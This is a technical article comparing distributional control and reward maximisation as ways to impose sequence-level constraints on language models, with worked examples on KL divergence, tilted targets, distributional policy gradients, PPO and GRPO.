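# Distributional control versus reward maximisation for imposing sequence-level constraints on language models

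## Constraints on whole outputs, and the terms needed to discuss them

Distributional control and reward maximisation are two ways of making a language model meet a requirement on its complete outputs. The requirement may apply to each output, such as that a program must compile or that a chatbot must never swear, or to the outputs taken together, such as that half of the biographies a model writes should be about women. In reward maximisation, developers score each output and train the model to raise the average score. In distributional control, they first specify how probable each possible output should be, staying as close as they can to the original model, and then train a model to match those probabilities. The two approaches share many techniques, and part of the dispute is over whether they are distinct.

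### Tokens and complete outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software that runs the model draws one, appends it and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the complete output x:

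a(x) = a(x₁) × a(x₂ | x₁) × … × a(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.09. The probabilities of all complete outputs add up to 1, so Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, define a language model as a probability distribution over complete sequences. This distribution is too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁸⁸ outputs of forty tokens. But anyone who has the model can draw samples from it and compute a(x) for a given output x. The same holds for the distribution of responses to a given prompt.

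If a text has to begin with certain words, generation can simply start from them. Requirements about the end are harder to meet when the model writes one token at a time. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) gives the examples of a line of exactly twelve syllables and a final word that rhymes with "time". To choose the next token correctly, one would have to know how likely the model is to finish the line successfully after each candidate.

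An invented case shows what goes wrong without that knowledge. Suppose a model opens 80% of its lines with "Once" and 20% with "Here". Lines that open with "Once" end in the right rhyme 1% of the time, and lines that open with "Here" do so 10% of the time. Among the lines that rhyme, 71% therefore open with "Here" (0.020 out of 0.028). A procedure that only blocks tokens that would immediately break the rule does not affect the first word, so it still opens 80% of lines with "Once". Its lines may all rhyme, but the proportions of the two openings differ from those among the model's own rhyming lines.

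Pachet and Roy prove that computing the missing probabilities exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, even for a requirement as simple as a fixed length. This is a worst-case result about models in general, and it does not rule out good approximations for a particular model.

Many practical requirements can't be settled until late in the output. A type checker can inspect a partial program at every step, as Loula and colleagues point out, whereas running the code gives much sparser guidance. The last clause can determine whether a text is toxic or whom a biography is about.

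### Features, detectors and constraints

A feature is a number φ(x) computed from a complete output x, often 1 if the output has some property and 0 if it does not. For example, a feature might be 1 if the output contains the word "amazing" and 0 otherwise. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) report in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* that about one in a thousand outputs from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, contains this word.

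The detector is whatever computes the feature. A text search is enough to detect the word "amazing". *VerIF* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, uses code to check length, format and keywords, and has a language model judge everything else, such as style. A detector that checks correctness, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, is usually called a verifier. Features can also take graded values, such as a classifier's score.

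Khalifa and colleagues write every requirement as a demand on the average of a feature:

E[φ(x)] = μ̄, for x drawn from the desired distribution

Here E stands for the average and μ̄ for the value the developer wants. If φ is always 0 or 1 and μ̄ is 1, every output must have the property, because any exception with nonzero probability would bring the average below 1. This is a pointwise constraint, such as the rule that the chatbot must never swear. If μ̄ is between 0 and 1, the constraint is distributional, such as the rule that half of the biographies should be about women. No single biography can meet or break a distributional constraint. A hybrid constraint combines the two types, as when every biography must be about a scientist and half of them about women. Khalifa and colleagues set this task for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, which initially wrote about women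 7.4% of the time and about scientists 1.2%.

Gender balance was the original motivation for this form of constraint, but it covers much more. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) mentions mixtures of languages, styles and solution strategies. Without intervention, the paper's model solved nearly all maths problems in English and wrote nearly all its programs in Python.

A target share must also specify whether it applies to each prompt or to all outputs together. Kulkarni and colleagues set their targets for each prompt, so the answers to any one question should be spread over five languages. A model that always answered a given question in the same language, but changed language between questions, could match the target mix overall and still fail on every prompt.

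### Rewards and the reference model

A reward is a score for one output. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a non-offensiveness reward, which is low for offensive texts. A verifier can supply the reward when there is a definite right answer. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) notes that without such an answer, as with creativity, the reward has to come from human feedback, a model of human preferences or another language model's annotations.

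For a pointwise constraint, the feature can serve directly as the reward, with 1 for an output that complies and 0 for one that doesn't. When there are several requirements, however, a combined reward may not enforce all of them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) adds up a weighted score for each instruction, so an output that obeys three instructions out of four can still earn most of the reward, whereas four pointwise constraints would rule it out. A distributional constraint has no feature that can serve directly as the reward, because no single output is right or wrong.

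The reference model, a, is the model before anyone imposes the constraint, such as the GPT-2 that writes biographies, 7.4% of which are about women. The trained model, π, is the model that developers adjust, and is called the policy in reinforcement learning. It usually starts as a copy of the reference model.

Researchers have some choice over which model counts as the reference. Kulkarni and colleagues' model hardly ever wrote mathematics in anything but English, so they first trained it on examples until all five languages appeared in its samples. They then used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference. After that step, staying close to the reference meant staying close to a model that already wrote in all five languages, rather than to the one they had downloaded.

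### KL divergence in both directions

Both approaches need a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and most of the work uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖r) = Σₓ q(x) log( q(x) / r(x) )

The sum runs over all outputs. For each one, the logarithm compares its probability under q with its probability under r, and the weight q(x) makes the sum an average over outputs drawn from q. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives any probability to an output with zero probability under r. Swapping q and r generally changes the result, because the average is then over outputs drawn from r.

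With only two outcomes the formula is short. If the first outcome has probability s under q and t under r, then

KL(q‖r) = s log(s/t) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − t))

Suppose the target is for 50% of biographies to be about women, and a model produces 7.4%. Using natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.926) = 0.65 when the average is taken over the target, and 0.074 log(0.074/0.5) + 0.926 log(0.926/0.5) = 0.43 when it is taken over the model.

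Throughout, forward KL means KL(p‖π), the average over the outputs of the target p, and reverse KL means KL(π‖p), the average over the outputs of the trained model. At the extremes the two come apart completely:

| Share of women in the target | Share the model produces | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.4% | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.69 | infinite |

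In the second row, forward KL is infinite because the model never produces half of what the target contains. Reverse KL stays small because everything the model does produce is in the target. In the third row, the model covers everything in the target but also produces outputs that the target excludes, so reverse KL is infinite.

Papers use the terms "forward" and "reverse" KL differently. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, define them relative to the target, as do Kulkarni and colleagues. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on training for mathematical reasoning, calls KL(a‖π) the forward direction, with the reference model in place of the target. A diagram in Khalifa and colleagues labels KL(p‖a) as forward, though it does not involve the trained model. The divergence of the trained model from the reference model, KL(π‖a), is best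 called neither forward nor reverse.

Divergence also depends on what counts as an outcome. The table counts all biographies of women as one outcome. A model that wrote only two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, equally often, would match the 50% target with zero divergence in both directions. Measured over complete outputs, its divergence from any varied target would be large or infinite. Kulkarni and colleagues match distributions over categories, while Khalifa and colleagues match distributions over complete outputs, so a low divergence does not mean the same thing in both papers.

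### Five outputs and two instructions

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses an example small enough to check by hand. A model has five possible outputs, and a verifier passes the first three.

| Output | Probability under the reference model | Passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | yes |
| 2 | 0.22 | yes |
| 3 | 0.18 | yes |
| 4 | 0.25 | no |
| 5 | 0.25 | no |

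The pass rate, the share of outputs that satisfy the check, is 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.50. The two failing outputs are the two most probable. Among the passing outputs, the reference model produces output 2 more than twice as often as output 1.

A developer could train this model either to raise its pass rate or to match a target distribution. Raising the pass rate means changing the probabilities so that the first three add up to more than 0.50. Developers generally do this with policy gradients, training methods that make high-scoring outputs more probable. A target distribution specifies five probabilities that add up to 1, and training brings the model's probabilities closer to them.

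Someone has to choose the five numbers, and two choices recur in the literature. The filtered distribution drops the failing outputs and keeps the passing ones in their old proportions. The tilted distribution makes passing outputs more probable without ruling out the rest. Following the first instruction requires only the verifier, while following the second instruction with either of these targets also requires the reference probabilities in the table.

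### Who holds which position

The distributional position comes from a group that began at Naver Labs Europe, a corporate research laboratory in France, where Elsahar and Dymetman worked and Khalifa was an intern. Kruszewski and colleagues have since applied it to formal mathematical proofs. Three of the four authors are still at the laboratory, and Dymetman is now independent. Reward maximisation has no comparable founding text, since it is what most people who train models with reinforcement learning do. Mittal and colleagues call training on task rewards the predominant method for improving models through feedback, and they cite several projects that drop any tie to the reference model. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty, β times KL(π‖a), from the average reward. Korbak and colleagues, who hold the third position, interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as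 the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) extends that interpretation to other ways of training and prompting models. The camps overlap. Dymetman counts other work by Korbak as part of the distributional line, and Kulkarni and colleagues, at Meta, use ordinary reinforcement learning tools to reach proportions specified in advance.

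## The case for specifying a target distribution

Khalifa and colleagues write down the distribution they want as a formula before they train anything. They call their method generation with distributional control.

Many distributions would raise the biography model's share of women from 7.4% to the desired 50%. A model that produced only two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, would reach 50% if it produced them equally often. So would a model that wrote gibberish, as long as half of its outputs used mostly female pronouns, because the detector in this experiment only compares the number of female pronouns with the number of all pronouns.

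Khalifa and colleagues choose among the candidates by their distance from the reference model. If c stands for any distribution whose feature averages have the required values, then

p = the c with the smallest KL(c‖a)

Open-ended writing has no standard answers to compare with, so the reference model's distribution is the best available guide to fluent text. KL(c‖a) is an average over the candidate c's outputs, so it is high when c often produces text that the reference model would hardly ever write. It is therefore high for a candidate that produces gibberish, and also for one that produces only the two biographies, since each has a minute probability under the reference model and would have to rise to 50%.

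### The form of the target

With a single yes-or-no feature, one can find the closest distribution by splitting KL(c‖a) into two parts. Outputs fall into two groups, biographies of women and everything else. The first part of the divergence comes from each group's share of the total, and the second from the proportions within each group. The requirement fixes the shares at 50% each, so the first part is the same for every candidate. The second part is zero if the candidate keeps the reference model's proportions within each group, and positive otherwise. The closest distribution therefore keeps those proportions, including the ratio of footballers to chemists among the women. It makes every biography of a woman 6.8 times as probable as before (0.5/0.074) and every other output 0.54 times as probable (0.5/0.926).

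With several features, the target has the general form

p(x) = a(x) exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x)) / Z

This is a tilted distribution. Each feature has a weight λ, which is positive if outputs with the feature should become more common and negative if they should become rarer. Z is the sum of the numerators over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an output has two of the features, its original probability is multiplied by both factors before dividing by Z. Two outputs with identical features keep their relative probabilities from the original model.

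The textbook proof that this is the closest distribution uses Lagrange multipliers. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives one that needs no calculus. Suppose some choice of weights gives p the required feature averages, and let c be any other distribution that has them. The ratio c/a equals c/p times p/a, so

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + the average of log(p(x)/a(x)) over c's outputs

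By the formula for p, log(p(x)/a(x)) is the weighted sum of x's features minus the constant log Z. Its average depends only on the feature averages, and those are the same for c as for p. Averaging over c's outputs therefore gives the same number as averaging over p's, which is KL(p‖a). This leaves

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

Mathematicians call this the Pythagorean identity because it resembles the theorem about right-angled triangles, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths and the right angle at p. Since KL(c‖p) is zero only when c and p are identical, every other candidate c has a strictly larger KL divergence from the reference model than p does, and the difference is exactly KL(c‖p).

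The proof assumes that suitable weights exist. For cases where they don't, Khalifa and colleagues rely on a theorem of Csiszár and Shields, which shows that if at least one distribution meets the requirements, there is a unique closest one, and tilted distributions can get arbitrarily close to it even when no finite weights reach it exactly. Contradictory requirements, such as 60% of biographies under fifty words and 60% over, have no solution.

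### Rules that apply to every output

A pointwise constraint is the main case in which no finite weight suffices. An exponential is never zero, so a tilted distribution always leaves some probability on outputs that break the rule. As λ grows, that probability shrinks towards zero and the distribution approaches the filtered distribution:

p(x) = a(x)/A if x passes, and 0 if it fails

Here A is the reference model's pass rate. All passing outputs have the same feature values, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their relative proportions don't change. The table below gives the numbers for Dymetman's five-output example. For comparison, the middle column shows a distributional constraint that sets the pass rate to 80%.

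| Output | Reference model | Tilted to an 80% pass rate | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (passes) | 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.20 |
| 2 (passes) | 0.22 | 0.352 | 0.44 |
| 3 (passes) | 0.18 | 0.288 | 0.36 |
| 4 (fails) | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 5 (fails) | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0 |
| KL from the reference model | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Output 2 is 2.2 times as probable as output 1 in every column. Other distributions also pass every time, but they are further from the reference model than the filtered distribution is. The filtered distribution has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the reference model, the minimum for any distribution that always passes. Always producing output 1 has a divergence of 2.30, which is the sum of that minimum and its divergence of 1.61 from the filtered distribution. Giving the three passing outputs a third each has a divergence of 0.745, only 0.052 more than the filtered distribution.

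The unavoidable part of the KL divergence is always log(1/A), where A is the fraction of the reference model's outputs that satisfy the constraint. Fully enforcing a rule that the model already obeys 99% of the time requires a divergence of at least 0.01 nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms). Requiring a word that appears in one output in a thousand takes at least 6.9 nats. A ban on swearing is therefore a small change to a model that seldom swears, while requiring a particular word is usually a very large one, although both are pointwise constraints.

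### Finding the weights

For distributional constraints, the developer still has to find λ, but cannot do so by summing over all possible outputs. Khalifa and colleagues estimate λ from samples using self-normalised importance sampling, which Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) had used to fit the same kind of weights in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*.

The developer draws a batch of outputs from the reference model, 20,000 in these experiments, and runs the detectors on them. For any trial value of λ, each sampled output gets the weight w = exp(λ·φ(x)), where λ·φ(x) is short for the weighted sum of its features. The weight is the factor by which the tilt would change that output's probability, before rescaling. The estimate of the feature averages under the tilted distribution is then

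(sum of w × φ over the samples) / (sum of w over the samples)

Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the need to know Z. The developer adjusts λ by gradient descent until the estimated averages are close to the required ones. The samples and their features stay the same, so trying a new λ takes almost no computation. The estimate is slightly biased for any finite number of samples but converges to the right value as the number grows.

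In a batch of 20,000 biographies at the reference model's rate, 1,480 would be about women and 18,520 would not. Each biography of a woman gets weight exp(λ) and each other biography gets weight 1. Biographies of women make up 50% of the total weight when 1,480 × exp(λ) equals 18,520, which happens at λ = 2.53.

The method has little information to work with when a feature is rare. If a feature appears in one output in ten thousand, the batch contains about two examples, and the developer has only those two from which to learn about outputs with that feature. The stopping rule can also introduce error. Khalifa and colleagues stop once the squared distance between the estimated and required averages falls below 0.01. With a single constraint, that tolerates an error of ten percentage points, so a search that starts from λ = 0 could stop at a target of 40% women, where λ is 2.12. Even a model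 trained perfectly towards that target would fall short of the required 50%.

A developer may also want to add a requirement later. Csiszár showed that tilting the reference model to meet the old requirements, then tilting the result to meet the old and new ones together, gives the same distribution as tilting the reference model once to meet them all. Khalifa and colleagues say that the existing weights can be reused directly, which in general must mean as a starting point, because the new requirement can change the weights that the old ones need. For example, if few of the scientists in the model's biographies are women, raising the share of scientists lowers the share of women, so the weight on women has to rise to compensate.

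### Raising 7.4% to 50%

For one yes-or-no feature there is no need to search, because λ has a formula. A tilt multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(λ), so if A is the reference model's rate and μ the desired share,

λ = log(μ/(1−μ)) + log((1−A)/A)

With A = 0.074 and μ = 0.5, the first logarithm is zero and λ = log(0.926/0.074) = 2.53. The two-outcome formula, with μ and A as the shares, gives the target a KL divergence of 0.65 nats from the reference model. The divergence over complete outputs is the same, because the tilt does not change the proportions within each group. The results for other shares with the same model are as follows.

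| Desired share of women | λ | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.43 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 2.53 | 0.65 |
| 75% | 3.63 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 4.72 | 2.03 |
| 99% | 7.12 | 2.52 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.60 |

The weight grows without limit as the share approaches 100%, while the divergence levels off at log(1/0.074) = 2.60.

Dymetman uses these formulas to argue that developers should state the share of passing outputs they want and derive the weight λ from it. To reach a 90% pass rate, λ must be 4.4 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, 2.2 if it passes half the time, and 0 if it already passes 90% of the time. A value of λ therefore means little without the reference model's pass rate. The same is true of the penalty strength β in reinforcement learning, which corresponds to 1/λ when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The formula requires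 an estimate of A, which developers can get by running the detector on a batch of samples.

### Training a model to match the target

The developer can now compute the numerator of the target, P(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)), for any given output. For a pointwise constraint, P(x) is simply a(x) for outputs that pass and zero for the rest. The developer still needs a way to generate text in proportion to P, because P is defined on complete outputs and a language model generates one token at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a model π to minimise the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π).

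If samples from p were available, this would be ordinary supervised training, in which each update makes a sampled text more probable. Parshakova and colleagues first obtained such samples by rejection: they drew outputs from the reference model and kept each one with a probability proportional to its weight. Rejection sampling needs an upper bound on the weights, and it becomes slow when it has to discard almost everything. A second paper dispenses with samples from p. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, draw outputs from some other distribution q, the proposal, and correct for the difference by weighting each update:

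change in θ = α × P(x)/q(x) × ∇ log π(x)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, α the learning rate, and ∇ log π(x) the direction to move θ to make x more probable. If q produces an output half as often as the target would, relative to other outputs, that output gets twice the weight when it appears. Using P instead of p only rescales the learning rate.

This is the distributional policy gradient. When the proposal is the model being trained, the algorithm looks almost exactly like REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm for raising an average reward, but with P(x)/π(x) in place of the reward R(x). To see the effect of this change, suppose that in the five-output example the model passes 80% of the time partway through training but overproduces output 2.

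| Output | Target | Current model | Reward | Weight P/π | Weight minus Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

All three passing outputs get the same reward, but the weight P/π is five times as large for output 1, which the model produces too rarely, as for output 2, which it produces too often. An output's weight falls as the model produces it more often. Once the model matches the target, every output it produces has weight Z, and the updates cancel out on average. With the plain reward, the updates cancel out on average for any model whose outputs all pass, regardless of their proportions.

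Parshakova and colleagues struggled to get the algorithm to converge when they sampled from the model being trained, partly, they suggest, because the sampling distribution kept changing. They got much better results by sampling from a fixed proposal and replacing it with the current model only when that model predicted validation data better. Khalifa and colleagues had no validation data, because their target came from a specification. They instead used importance sampling to estimate KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q), where p is the target, π the trained model and q the proposal, and replaced q with π when π was closer to p. They call this version KL-adaptive.

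Replacing the proposal matters most for rare properties. The reference model is the first proposal, and if a word appears in one in ten thousand of its outputs, most batches of 2,048 samples do not contain it. Every weight in such a batch is zero, and the model does not change. After a few successful updates, the trained model produces the word more often, so sampling from it yields more useful examples. Khalifa and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive proposals on "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which appear in roughly one output in a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand respectively. They ran each comparison for 10,000 updates with three random seeds. The adaptive versions converged much faster, and the advantage grew as the word became rarer. Judging closeness by KL divergence or by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, made no visible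 difference.

### Subtracting a baseline

The weights P/π are never negative, so each time the algorithm samples output 2, the update makes it more probable, even though it is already too common in the table. Its probability falls only because the updates for outputs 1 and 3 lower it by more than its own updates raise it. Over many samples the updates average out correctly, but in a small batch the result depends heavily on which outputs are sampled.

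A standard remedy in reinforcement learning is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every reward. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) applied this to the distributional policy gradient. The baseline is usually the average reward, which here is the average of P(x)/π(x) over the model's outputs. This equals the sum of P(x), which is Z. The last column of the table shows the weights after subtracting Z = 0.5. Outputs that are too common now have negative weights, and those that are too rare have positive ones. Subtracting a constant does not bias the average update, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing all outputs equally changes nothing.

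The calculation also shows why this algorithm is not a form of reward maximisation. The average of P(x)/π(x) is Z for any model that covers the target, so training cannot raise it. Because Z is fixed, developers can improve their estimate of it with samples from the whole training run, whereas the average reward in ordinary reinforcement learning changes with every update. When the samples come from a separate proposal q, the baseline becomes Z × π(x)/q(x).

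Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten tasks with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. For one of them, the requirement that every output contain the word "amazing", they varied the batch size and counted how many samples training took before half the outputs complied:

| Version | Batch size | Samples needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| With baseline | 256 | 1 million |
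| With baseline | 2,048 | 4 million |
| Without baseline | 256 | never reached |

With the baseline, the small batches took about 3,900 updates and the large ones about 1,950, so the small batches needed twice as many updates but a quarter of the samples. The baseline also helped at every batch size on a task with four topic quotas of 25% each. Direct measurements on two tasks, with three seeds each, confirmed that updates varied less with the baseline. The sample counts come from a single word and a small model, and 50% is only halfway to what the constraint requires. They are good evidence that noisy updates were slowing the method, but weaker evidence of how many samples another task would need.

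### Where the idea comes from

Most of the mathematics is decades old. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that when only some averages are known, one should choose the least specific distribution that fits them, which is the one with the greatest entropy. Generation with distributional control reduces to this rule if the reference model gives every output the same probability. Imre Csiszár developed the geometry of closest distributions, including the Pythagorean identity, in a 1975 paper and later work.

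Language researchers applied the idea to whole sentences in the late 1990s. Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999), in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, allowed any computable property of a sentence as a feature. To find useful features, they parsed real text and text from a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, and compared how often grammatical patterns occurred in each. Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu set out the general approach in 2001. Khalifa and colleagues found that paper only while preparing the final version of their own.

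The older models did not catch on. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, a survey of methods from that period, gives several reasons. Training them required slow sampling methods, simpler techniques could capture most of the same features, and the gain was small. If knowing that a sentence is grammatical saves one bit of information per sentence, the saving per word is tiny. The small gain matters less when the aim is control. Researchers at the time judged a feature by how much it improved text prediction, whereas a developer who wants half of the biographies to be about women cares about the feature itself. The sampling difficulty remained, and the distributional policy gradient addresses it.

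In 2019, Parshakova and colleagues introduced global autoregressive models, which multiply a neural language model's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of features. They chose the weights so that the model's feature averages matched those in the training data. Khalifa and colleagues kept this form but let the developer specify the averages.

### Checking the specification and the training separately

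Proponents of specifying a target distribution argue mainly that it lets a developer state and check the goal separately from the training. Khalifa and colleagues complain that most other work trains a model to improve certain metrics without defining what the best solution would be. If such a model produces poor results, it is hard to tell whether the objective was wrong or the training failed to achieve it.

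Suppose a trained model writes about women 37% of the time when the developer asked for 50%. The developer can check whether the target itself has a share of 50% by reweighting samples from the reference model, without any training. An estimate of KL(p‖π) then shows how far the model π is from the target p. If the target is right and the divergence is large, the remedy is longer training, a better algorithm or a different network. If the divergence is close to zero and the outputs are still unsatisfactory, more training will not help, and the developer has to change the target's weights, features or reference model.

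Parshakova and colleagues' experiments illustrate the distinction between specifying a target and training a model to match it. They generated random strings of thirty zeros and ones that all contained a certain pattern, trained a small reference model on some of them, and fitted feature weights to the same data. Because they had generated the data, they knew the lowest prediction error any model could achieve. With 500 training strings, the final model's error was 18% above that minimum. The excess came from the target, which they had built from too little data. The distributional policy gradient's error was within 1% of what training on true samples from the target achieved, and the trained models matched their targets almost perfectly. With 20,000 strings, the excess error was 0.6%.

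The check is less exact for natural language because nobody knows the true divergence. The estimate of KL(p‖π) relies on samples from the proposal, so if the proposal rarely produces some kind of text that the target contains, the estimate can miss the model's failure to produce it.

The complaint applies only partly to reward maximisation with a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues prove that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence from a tilted distribution, a(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where r(x) is the reward. This objective therefore also has a definite best solution, and one could measure a model's distance from it. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak's 2024 doctoral thesis, treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching for this reason.

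The proponents reply that this target results from a reward and a value of β that has no clear meaning of its own, rather than from the developer's choice. In the biographies example, a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, with β set to 1/2.53 (about 0.40), has exactly the 50% distribution as its best solution. But to arrive at 0.40, the developer must first decide on 50%, measure the reference model's 7.4% and calculate λ.

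## The case for maximising a score

Developers who maximise a reward can skip these calculations and directly raise the average score R(x) of the model's outputs:

J = Σₓ π(x) R(x)

The basic method has no KL penalty.

### From a score to an update

The sum runs over far too many outputs to compute. Two lines of algebra turn its gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters, into an average that developers can estimate from samples:

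∇J = Σₓ R(x) ∇π(x)

= Σₓ π(x) R(x) ∇ log π(x)

The first line holds because an output's reward does not depend on the parameters, and the second because ∇ log π(x) equals ∇π(x)/π(x). A developer can therefore use the REINFORCE algorithm, which draws a batch of outputs from the model, scores them, and makes each one more probable in proportion to its score.

The derivation never differentiates R(x), so the detector can be anything that returns a number, such as a Python script, a compiler or another language model. The drawback is noise. Since log π(x) is a sum over tokens, a single score at the end pushes all of them in the same direction, including those that didn't affect the score. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise, and the difference is called the advantage.

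Each batch is also good for only one update, because the formula averages over the current model's outputs and the update changes the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which gets several updates out of a batch. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ between its probability now and its probability when the model wrote the output. It then maximises the average of

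min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage and clip moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. Take ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10, and an advantage of 1. Raising the probability to 0.12 raises the objective from 1 to 1.2, and raising it further gains nothing. With an advantage of −1, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.08.

Schulman and colleagues compared ways of reusing samples on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Reusing samples without any safeguard scored −0.39, while clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74.

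Clipping always compares the model with the version that wrote the latest batch, so it does not tie the model to the reference model. A token whose probability rises by 20% per batch goes from 1% to 6% in ten batches. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that within a batch, clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence.

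### Comparing answers to the same prompt

To get a baseline, PPO trains a second network that predicts the reward. For language models this network is typically as large as the model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the baseline. The usual formula also divides by the standard deviation of the scores:

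Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves the memory the second network would need, but that developers often sample far more answers per prompt than with PPO because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt whose answer must consist of exactly three bullet points, mention Paris, and avoid the word "travel". If the model writes four answers, the developer could reward each one for the share of requirements it meets, or reward only those that meet all three.

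| Answer | Requirements met | Reward (share met) | Advantage | Reward (all or nothing) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the first reward, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Training makes A more probable and D less probable, while B and C have no effect. With the second reward, B, C and D all become less probable by the same amount, even though D is worse. Without A, the second reward would be 0 for every answer in the group and the model would learn nothing from them, while the first would still separate D from B and C.

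Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If one answer in sixteen passes, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1 for each passing answer when half of them pass. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, among later variants of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO drops the division because it introduces a bias, and DAPO discards prompts for which no answer succeeds.

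### Turning constraints into scores

Researchers have developed much of the practice of reward maximisation on instruction-following tasks, where a user's request includes conditions such as a length or a keyword. For many of these conditions, a short program can check the output and return 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. IFEval, the standard test, has 25 types of these checkable conditions. When a request has several conditions, the reward may be a weighted sum of the results, as in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, or the share of conditions that pass. *VISA* (2026) uses the share for instructions about images, and computes it with the same checks it used to filter its synthetic training data.

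Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, give a more general formula:

reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

Here α and β are weights the developer chooses, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. An answer loses no points for missing a bonus criterion and gains none for respecting a penalty criterion. For their instruction-following experiment, the researchers made every criterion required, which reduces the formula to the share of criteria met.

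*VerIF* averages two scores, one from its code checks and one from its judge, the language model QwQ-32B. Each score is 1 if every condition of its type holds and 0 otherwise, so the reward is 0, 0.5 or 1. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) scores each condition separately and replaces the large judge with a small classifier that returns a probability. The classifier takes 0.3 seconds per group of answers, compared with 35.7 for QwQ-32B, but agrees less well with human rankings (a rank correlation of 0.61 instead of 0.73). *STAIF* (2026) uses preference training for the conditions that need judgement and verifiable rewards for those that code can check.

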